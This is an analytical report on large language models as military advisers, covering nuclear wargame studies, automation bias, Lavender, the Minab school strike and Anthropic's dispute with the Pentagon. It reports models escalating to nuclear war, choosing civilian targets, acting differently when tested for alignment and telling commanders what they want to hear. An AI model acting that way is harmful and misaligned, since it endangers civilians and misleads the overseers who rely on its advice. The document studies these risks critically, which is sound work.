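Another of Payne's examples, presented as a failure of foresight, is less convincing because Gemini's forecast was fairly close to GPT-5.2's choice. Gemini's assessment included a warning that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

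### Whether the model or the game escalates

The scoring in Payne's simulation favors whoever escalates more. After each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Some rules reduce this advantage, such as limits on what strategic nuclear threats can gain and losses of forces on both sides, but a side that makes a concession will still usually lose ground. The rules therefore partly explain why no one made concessions and why the more aggressive player succeeded.

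The rules can't be the whole explanation, because different models behaved very differently under them. In one scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw less escalation with a different design. Their AI players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and at first set their own goals. In a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, the players avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war. The game escalated to nuclear use only when that country had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

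They ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the objectives or the free-form moves explain why their results differ from Payne's. Panda and Reddie put more weight on the training texts. Payne suspects that training on human ratings, which rewards harmless-sounding answers, made GPT-5.2 restrained only until it came under pressure. These explanations could all be true.

If League and Dawson are right about objectives, their result is less reassuring for a headquarters than it first appears, because military orders nearly always state an objective. An adviser that drafts a plan to achieve that objective is in the same position as the country that escalated, unless the commander also states in the order what they would rather lose than fight a nuclear war over.

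### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent or a score. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also supplies planning software to the American military. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models recommended an action for the country in each scenario, choosing from a fixed list. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

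The models looked much more restrained here than in Payne's games. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. When asked whether a country should seek its own nuclear weapons, the models advised against it at least 99 percent of the time.

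Part of the contrast with Payne comes from what each study counts. Payne reports the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, while the benchmark reports the share of single answers that choose one. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 32 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it, still well short of the 95 percent Payne reports. GPT-5.2 took both tests, so for that model a change of version can't explain the rest of the gap. Differences in the rules, the opponent and the deadlines are more likely reasons.

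#### Unstable answers

Many answers in the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, a figure that ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Suppose a headquarters uses a model that, for a given prompt, recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An officer who asks once has an 80 percent chance of not learning that the model sometimes recommends this. If two officers ask separately, there is a 32 percent chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) that only one receives the nuclear recommendation, and each would also receive a reason for the advice they got.

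Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness. Reducing the randomness would probably make repeated answers more alike, but it could also hide from the commander that the choice was close. Consistency is also not a sign of good judgment. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

The wording of a question also affects the advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let five older models answer in their own words. The answers differed far more than a change of phrasing would explain, and rewording the prompt could change the decision. Answers were more consistent when the question was how to respond to a specific incident, probably because fewer replies made sense. This suggests that a commander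 will get more consistent advice by asking how to respond to one intrusion into his airspace than by asking what to do about the crisis.

The language a model is used in can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) proposes asking in Japanese, and Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. This is awkward for an alliance, since two members could ask the same model the same question in different languages and get different advice.

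Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect. The models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and in a smaller check the models' answers often mentioned them, for instance China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark can't be used to distinguish a sensible adjustment from a stereotype, because it has no correct answers and no answers from human experts.

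### Legal limits

Some military recommendations are wrong on any reading of the law, even though strategy may have no agreed right answers. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 followed that rule when they acted for countries at war. The test used 90 simulated crises set in three regions.

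All three models selected civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also scored each action by the civilian casualties it was likely to cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have made the models look safer than they were.

The models were unmodified commercial products, choosing from a catalogue of actions that included strikes on civilian objects. A headquarters could prevent some of the errors by keeping such objects off its target list, but not all of them, since lists go out of date and many targets have both civilian and military uses. The gap between LLaMA and Gemini is perhaps the more practical finding, because an army that picks a model for its price or speed may also be choosing how often its staff will have to reject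 an unlawful suggestion.

### Comparisons with people

An error rate means little to a commander unless he knows how often his staff would make the same error. Few of these experiments compare AI with people, and those that do give mixed results.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of options that groups of American students had used in four crisis exercises. In the first round, Gemini and Claude matched the students' choices most often, a little over half the time, and Grok matched them least often, a quarter of the time. In the second round, the match rates fell to between 16 and 33 percent. That is roughly what chance would give, since the menus had three to six options and picking at random would produce a match 17 to 33 percent of the time.

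That doesn't make the models' choices worse, because students are not experienced commanders and nobody scored either side's decisions for quality. Both groups also chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' explanations are more worrying because their emphasis was on stability and cooperation, with little about adversaries, even as the actions became harsher. A commander who read the explanation more carefully than the plan might think he was approving milder actions.

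The game Colonel Blotto is a cleaner test because it has a winner. Each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the opponent's division, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. In *Not Yet* (2026), people outperformed LLMs, even when the tournament had equal numbers of human and machine strategies. The best human entries put strong forces on five battlefields and kept some force on four others. The models' entries were legal and plausible but poorly matched to what other players did. A commander might miss this sort of weakness when he reads a course of action without someone playing the enemy.

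Machines can do better at strategy when they use more than a language model. Bakhtin and colleagues reached human-level play at *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals, in 2022 by combining language models with strategic reasoning. An AI-DSS could similarly pair an LLM with a planning program that searches for the enemy's best reply. But war is harder to practise for than a board game, because neither side knows all the rules or where all the forces are.

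Models may also be useful even when they don't pick the best move. Panda and Reddie doubt that models can replace human players, but would use them to help players think through an adversary's possible responses. For this purpose, one good suggestion in ten can be valuable if someone has time to review all ten.

### What happened to staffs at the Army War College

The experiments described so far tested models by themselves. Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which officers used an LLM as an adviser. The system was Scale AI's Donovan, running GPT-4o.

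In the first case, a team on a staff course asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and about thirty minutes into play the team realised it wouldn't work. One member still defended it: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the delay nearly cost the team the game.

This is a clear example of anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first suggestion they receive. Human suggestions also have this effect, particularly when they come from a senior officer. The exercise doesn't show whether officers would have abandoned a colleague's flawed plan any sooner.

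In the second case, students drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they were able to depart from its advice. The facilitator then noticed that the students had left out Taiwan, which the model had never prompted them to consider. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models, by design, cannot reason their way to anything unprecedented.

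The case doesn't support so strong a claim. Taiwan is a familiar concern in a crisis between China and the United States, and the students missed it too. Wilcox and Metcalf don't describe anyone asking Donovan what the proposal had overlooked. The more modest conclusion seems right: an adviser that answers only the question it receives will often miss what the questioner missed. A staff could guard against this by routinely asking what a proposal leaves out, and it would be easy to test whether that helps.

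Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They also mention earlier work with Army staff officers in which LLMs were unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory. Ordinary software can do the calculations and measure distances on a map, so those two weaknesses may be easier to fix than the anchoring.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

The studies put models in quite different roles, and only one of them watched officers take advice.

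| Study | What the model did | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Led a nuclear power against another model | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended one action from a list | None |
| Drinkall | Chose actions for a country over many turns | None |
| Solopova and colleagues | Chose actions for countries and organisations | Student groups |
| Wilcox and Metcalf | Advised officers and students | No control group reported |

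A simulated leader's choice takes effect immediately, but a real adviser's recommendation has to pass a commander, a staff and usually a lawyer. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that humans will keep control over nuclear use. The people who review a reckless proposal may stop it, or they may give it credibility by passing it on, as the team with the flawed plan did. We don't know whether human review makes nuclear use more or less likely, so Payne's 95 percent can't serve as an estimate of how often AI-advised governments would use nuclear weapons, or as an upper or lower limit.

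The prompts also matter. Payne told the models that one leader was cautious and the other unpredictable with a high tolerance for risk, and some of the bravado in the transcripts repeats those descriptions. He answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a fair reply about differences between models, but it is weaker evidence about the overall level of aggression, since every game included the same two characters. An AI military adviser would have different instructions, classified documents and perhaps additional training. Jensen and colleagues therefore want every system tested separately, in the form people will use.

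Newer models may behave better or worse than any of these. Payne expected that newer versions would soon overtake the three he tested, and Drinkall's were older still. A more capable model might predict an enemy's response more accurately, or it might just argue more persuasively for a bad plan. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. They may tell a commander what he seems to want to hear.

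The simulations are still useful for showing that a failure is possible. Their instability findings also carry over fairly directly to real use, since an officer also asks a question and gets one answer. But a commander can't use the simulations to estimate how often an adviser will mislead him.

### What a valid test would measure

A test of an adviser should compare the decisions people make with and without it. Comparable staffs could work on the same scenario for the same amount of time, some with the AI adviser and others with their usual software. Each staff would face trained human opponents who knew which system it might be using and were free to deceive it. This would show whether the adviser improved the plan the commander adopted, not just the draft.

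The three tasks need separate scores. For facts, evaluators can count errors and important omissions. For forecasts, they can ask for probabilities and check whether events rated at 70 percent happen about seven times in ten. They should look separately at the turns when the opponent changed course. Recommendations are harder to score, but experienced officers could rate the plans without knowing who or what wrote them, and the game would show how well each plan worked against an opponent.

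*WARBENCH* (2026) warns that most current tests rely on measures of tactical success, such as enemy casualties and ground gained, which can favour plans based on attrition. Tests therefore need to score legal breaches and civilian harm separately, so that a quick victory can't offset them.

Evaluators should make some of the advice deliberately wrong. If they include a plan that needs more trucks than the division owns, they can record how many staffs notice, how long they take and whether they drop the plan. Giving other staffs the same bad plan under a human planner's name would answer the question that the War College exercise left open. Evaluators should also repeat and reword each prompt, and report how often the recommendation changes.

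The referee can distort the result as well. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study that has not been peer reviewed, had AI referees judge 378 player actions from nine games, keeping the dice rolls the same. Running a referee a second time changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes when it could only adjust a rulebook's figure, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the odds freely. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but total successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. An adviser could therefore seem to win or lose a close game because of the referee, and the final score might not show it.

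Part of this programme would be cheap. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs with a single model could show whether escalation depends on explicit objectives or on menus of moves. Trials with officers would cost far more, because an officer who has already seen a scenario can no longer respond to it as new.

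## When advice becomes the decision

A staff is still making its own decisions if it rejects a deliberately bad plan from its software, but if it approves bad plans as readily as good ones, the software is making the decisions, no matter who signs the order.

### Delegation in law and in practice

A commander who delegates a choice still answers for the result. Similarly, the law of armed conflict requires the people who plan or approve an attack to take feasible precautions, including checking that the target is military. They may use software for the checking, but they still have the legal duty to take these precautions.

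Ordinary delegation is explicit. A brigade commander who tells a battalion commander which bridges he may destroy without asking knows what authority he has given away and can take it back. With an AI adviser, delegation can happen without anyone announcing it or even noticing. A commander has in practice delegated a choice if he would approve the recommendation whether it was good or bad. His approval rate alone doesn't show whether he has done this, because an officer who accepts 98 recommendations out of 100 may just have a very good adviser. Finding out requires checking whether he rejects bad recommendations.

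A commander can in effect delegate a decision to advisory software because of what it shows him, how it ranks the options, and how long he has to choose.

Every staff filters what reaches the commander, but an LLM that summarises reports may also remove clues about how far to trust them. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, makes this point in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. Suppose an engineer who walked underneath a bridge and a driver who passed it at dusk both report that it is intact. If the software rewrites both reports in the same fluent style, the commander has no reason to prefer the engineer's.

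Commanders also influence the answers by how they ask the questions. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, warns in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that a chatbot knows only one user's side of a dispute, and that users can reword a question until they get the answer they want. He worries most about generals, who often hear what subordinates think they want to hear and now have a "yes man" available at all hours. Burke has no measurements of officers, but Washington Technology describes a Princeton study in which talking to a popular chatbot had much the same effect as seeing confirming evidence, making people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

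The weight that software gives each factor can also determine which option it ranks first. In an invented example, a headquarters can destroy an enemy gun near a village with a large bomb in ten minutes, or with a smaller one in forty, when another aircraft arrives. The software scores the large bomb 9 for speed and 4 for civilian safety, and the small bomb 5 and 9. If speed counts for 70 percent of the total and civilian safety for the rest, the large bomb ranks first, by 7.5 to 6.2. If speed counts for 40 percent, the small bomb does, by 7.4 to 6.0. The order changes when the weight on speed is about 56 percent. Whoever set that weight, perhaps an engineer a year earlier, has made much of the decision, and a commander who sees only the final ranking has no reason to suspect it.

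Even a commander who has seen all the information and disagrees with the ranking needs time to act on it. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while rejecting it can mean finding the evidence, arguing with the staff and losing the aircraft to another task. A shortage of time therefore favours whatever the software proposed. Other people often create that time pressure. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that about two weeks into any conflict, forces have worked through their prepared target list and commanders begin demanding new targets.

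### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants practised on five pictures of aircraft and then saw ten more, partly or wholly obscured. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds a "team member" then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had finished extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its answer was right.

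Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because nobody had a reason to switch when the adviser agreed. The advice was wrong in as many conditions as it was right, so the adviser should have disagreed with the participant about half the time. If nearly all the switches came in those rounds, participants gave way in almost half of their disagreements with an adviser that was no more accurate than chance.

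With other factors held constant, participants with the least background in AI switched to the algorithm's answer 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. Participants who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every one right. Describing the algorithm as thoroughly tested raised switching by only about two percentage points, and harder pictures raised it by only three or four.

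Some of this is ordinary deference to any adviser. A fully trained human analyst persuaded people slightly more often than a fully trained algorithm did. The algorithm was more persuasive only when both were still in training.

The experiment's main weakness is that it counts every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which are good uses of the adviser. Among participants who did badly when practising, accuracy in using the algorithm rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 with greater knowledge of AI. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently. This is plausible for a seven-second glance at a picture, but less so for a decision by a colonel with twenty years' training who expects an inquiry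 if he gets it wrong.

Training doesn't make people immune, however. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot air defence system's tracking and identification software contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

Wharton researchers found in January 2026, according to Washington Technology, that people using LLMs spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender." The evidence from serving officers is weaker because the Army War College exercises were too small to show how often this happens.

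### Rejecting good advice, and losing the ability to judge it

People also ignore machines that are right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Telling reviewers to trust the machine less might therefore make them undervalue its predictions even more, without getting them to put in more effort.

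Agarwal and colleagues find that the best arrangement is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's full prediction. This looks sensible for fact-checking, where someone can correct a mistake the next day, but it would be dangerous for air strikes, because software can be confident in an outdated record when nothing in its data contradicts it.

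Horowitz and Kahn note that people become warier of a system after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. An officer who saw the software label a tractor as a rocket launcher on Monday might ignore its warning about a real launcher on Thursday, and that launcher might then kill some of his own troops. Their deaths would be as much a result of misjudging the software as a mistaken strike would be, though an inquiry might never trace them to the warning he ignored.

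An officer must be able to do at least some of the work himself to know which recommendations to reject. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, told Defense One that people who use AI more will use their brains differently and need to stay able to criticise its output. Today's senior planners learned by building target lists and supply schedules by hand. Officers who start their careers by approving the software's lists may never learn to recognise a bad one. Dehghani adds that LLMs can discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches they use to spot rare exceptions.

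Most of the research on skill loss concerns civilians, and no published study has shown a targeting cell getting worse at its job after adopting AI. Some skills also matter less than others. A headquarters can do without people who copy figures between spreadsheets quickly, as long as somebody can still tell when a figure is absurd. But Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring the effects, so a decline in skills could go unnoticed until the software failed.

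### Better advice with weaker review

A more accurate adviser can leave a command with almost as many mistakes as before if people check it less. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Older software, careful review | Better software, hurried review | Better software, careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 | 20 |
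| Share of errors caught | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 18 | 4 |

The better software makes one-fifth as many errors, but hurried reviewers let 18 of them through, almost as many as the 20 that careful reviewers let through with the older software. Careful reviewers of the better software would have let through only four. If the headquarters also uses the time it saves to process 2,000 recommendations, hurried reviewers would let 36 errors through, nearly twice as many as under the old system.

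The drop in care is understandable. A reviewer of the older software finds something wrong with every tenth recommendation, which keeps him alert, while a reviewer of the newer one may look at fifty to find a single error. Careful checking also throws out some good advice. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations from the older software, they lose 45 good ones and catch 80 errors, while with the newer software they lose 49 and catch only 16. A commander might reasonably decide that this isn't worth it for truck schedules. For air strikes, though, those 16 errors could mean 16 homes or schools, and catching them may justify losing 49 valid targets for a day.

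It is hard to establish how long reviewers have. In Iran, there were 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, an average of one every 2.9 minutes across the whole command.

That rate of output doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Fifty teams working in parallel could keep up that pace while each spending about two hours and 24 minutes per target, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war began. But a single officer who had to approve every target during those four days would have had less than three minutes for each, even without sleep.

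The evidence of haste is somewhat more direct. In earlier conflicts, staffs could take hours to prepare proposed target lists and check that each target fitted the aims of the operation. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with a Pentagon review who say that Maven helped compress much of that work into minutes. Their account covers the preparation of lists, but not how long a lawyer or a commander looked at any one target.

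### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in +972 Magazine and Local Call with six Israeli intelligence officers about the Israeli military's Lavender system. They said Lavender had at one stage marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. For suspected junior militants, the main check was that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles.

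The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions in international law and the military's own directives.

The two accounts differ partly over what to call the software, since a database that combines several sources into a score could fit both descriptions. The substantive disagreement is over whether the independent examination took place. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would help to settle that, but neither has become public.

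If the officers are right, the check was too narrow as well as too short. Checking a target's sex can reveal an error only when the software has flagged a woman. If it has confused a militant with a male cousin who uses his old phone, the cousin would pass however long the officer spent confirming that he was a man. An error rate of 10 percent across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. That figure is extrapolated from a sample and is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake.

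### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

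The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to Just Security, the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard used other buildings on the same block, and these were lawful targets. But by about 2017, walls and entrances separated the school from the military area, according to commercial satellite images described in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Images from the following year showed brightly painted structures and a football field.

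Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's internal inquiry comes from a single Bloomberg investigation that relied on anonymous officials. The account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Many other outlets have summarised it, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The officials describe a series of small failures. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that people reviewed the building again in later years without updating the main database, which still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Inattention may be one reason. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for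 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China.

Then the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map civilian areas and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

The Free Press Journal repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. But images from about 2019 should have shown it, since the football field was visible in 2018. Either the images were older than that or somebody misread them, which would be a different failure.

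#### What is known about AI's part

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials have acknowledged using Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. Maven was therefore part of the process that produced the day's strikes, but there is no public evidence that it malfunctioned or that any software ordered the attack.

Some personnel at Central Command allegedly relied too heavily on Maven. Officials involved in the inquiry say these personnel expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do in this case. Palantir replies in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

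Both sides could be telling the truth. The officers may have left the checking to Maven when the company had never agreed that Maven would do it, which would mean nobody had taken on the task. The Free Press Journal cites people familiar with Palantir's contracts who say that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract covers.

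It is still unknown whether Maven proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list, or only displayed an entry that planners had already taken from the database. The role of Anthropic's Claude, which was then part of Maven, is also unclear. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts may overlap, since a "point of interest" might later become a target. Nobody has published a record connecting Claude to the school.

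It is also unclear whether a slower staff without AI would have spared the school, because it would have started from the same wrong database entry. With a few more hours, someone might have looked at a recent image and noticed the football field, or might have trusted the entry as earlier reviewers apparently did.

Better software might have helped more than extra time. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such a tool could have saved the school if it had had access to the analyst's 2019 note or a current satellite image. With access only to the main database, it might have found no inconsistencies, which would have given the officers one more reason to believe the target was valid.

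The Pentagon's own report, which officials say has been nearly complete for months, could answer some of this. In October 2026, senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest but had not set a date, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft provisions in both houses of Congress would force its release.

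### Who answers for a bad recommendation

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans retain the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. If so, humans are also answerable for the result. The outcome of legal disputes about Minab depends on what the people involved knew and what they should have checked.

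Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reported use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The state would then have broken the law, but convicting an individual of a war crime is harder because a prosecutor must generally prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* contends that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of such a mental state, and that the failure at Minab was obvious enough to count. In September 2026, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. Its report isn't binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed it.

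An officer might claim in his defence that he sincerely believed Maven had checked the intelligence. If he did, it is hard to say that he knowingly accepted the risk of hitting a school. But his belief would have to be reasonable, which depends on what he learned about the system from his training and his superiors. The defence fails if his superiors told him that Maven didn't check its sources, but if they told him that it did, much of the blame shifts to them.

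The companies accept little of the responsibility, as Palantir's denial shows. Amnesty International USA also reports that Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used his company's software to choose targets in Iran, and pointed to the human who makes the final decision. But it may be wrong to hold only that person responsible. Other people separated the two databases, cut the civilian-protection teams and demanded 1,000 targets in a day. Their decisions left the officer who approved the target less able to catch the error, and they could have foreseen that.

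Defenders of the software reply that staffs without it make the same mistakes. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes former military officials who told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame" for Minab, because people had supplied Maven with stale data. Lawfare also blames the Pentagon, and cites the August 2021 American strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification.

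An older and even closer case, which involved no LLM, is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. American aircraft struck the embassy in the belief that it was a Yugoslav arms agency, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy in the right place, and that no stage of human review had caught the mistake.

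These cases are good evidence against the claim that removing AI would prevent another Minab. But AI can still affect the danger, because the number of mistakes depends on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. In another invented example, a staff working by hand strikes 100 targets and misidentifies one. Software halves the error rate to one in 200, but the staff now strikes 1,000 targets and makes five mistakes. The army could truthfully say that its targeting had become twice as accurate, but the commander would still have to account for what he did to check each of the five misidentified targets.

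## How much control the supplier keeps

Palantir, rather than the officers using Maven, changed the software after the Minab strike. A company that builds an AI adviser can often alter it long after the sale, and may be able to stop it from working. How much of this power the company keeps depends mainly on where the software runs and who has to approve a new version.

The most useful test case is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude, the LLM that was part of Maven. Anthropic refused to permit two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon excluded the company as a national security risk. In 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results.

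### What a supplier can do after the sale

A supplier's influence begins with training. If a company trains its model to leave doubtful reports out of summaries, every headquarters that uses the model will get summaries that sound too certain, and officers will see nothing on their screens that explains why.

Training also affects what the model refuses to do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this. A military headquarters could have the same problem if an officer asked how a nerve agent spreads downwind and the model refused to answer, as it might refuse a would-be poisoner.

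Usage terms are promises in a contract about what the customer will not do with the model. They don't block those uses by themselves, so an officer who ignores them may still get an answer, although his government has then broken the contract.

When a supplier updates or replaces its model, the same prompt can produce different advice. A prompt that a staff tested in March, for example, may produce a different ranking of targets in June. If the supplier also runs the model on its own computers, it can filter requests or cut off a customer.

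A supplier that has no off switch can still withdraw by declining to sell the next version, much as Google withdrew from Project Maven.

### What remains on a classified network

The supplier loses much of this control once a copy of the model runs on the government's own systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of this. It describes Claude Gov, the version Anthropic made for national security users. The table compares Claude Gov with a model that the supplier hosts itself.

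| Means of influence | Model hosted by the supplier | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The supplier decides | Anthropic decides, before delivery |
| Refusals | Trained into the model, with filters that may also block requests | Trained into the model, but its monitor cannot block requests |
| Usage terms | The supplier may be able to detect breaches | Anthropic cannot see breaches or prevent them |
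| Updates | The supplier can replace the model | The Pentagon tests a new model and decides whether to use it |
| Hosting | The supplier may be able to see and change what runs | Anthropic has no access |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can cut off service | Anthropic can only decline to supply new models or support |

The Claude Gov column relies on declarations by Anthropic's own staff. They would be weaker evidence if the government had disputed them, but it didn't, even though it had the systems and a strong reason to do so. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court on March 17 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he no longer made the claim about shutting it off. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern."

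A deployed copy of Claude doesn't change on its own, but it does go out of date. If Anthropic stopped supplying the Pentagon in March, the existing copy would work as before in April. A year later, it would have no information about an enemy missile that had entered service since then unless someone gave it the documents, and rival models would probably have improved. Withdrawal would therefore weaken a headquarters over months, which is a real harm but a very different danger from a company being able to shut the system off during a battle.

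Other companies may have more day-to-day control than the model's developer. Anthropic simply delivers Claude to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. In a system like Maven, the contractor's software helps determine which documents the model receives and how its answers appear on screen. A state that has secured its copy of the model can still depend on the company that maintains the rest of the system.

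### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." The Pentagon accepted these terms until autumn 2025, when the two sides began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on those two uses.

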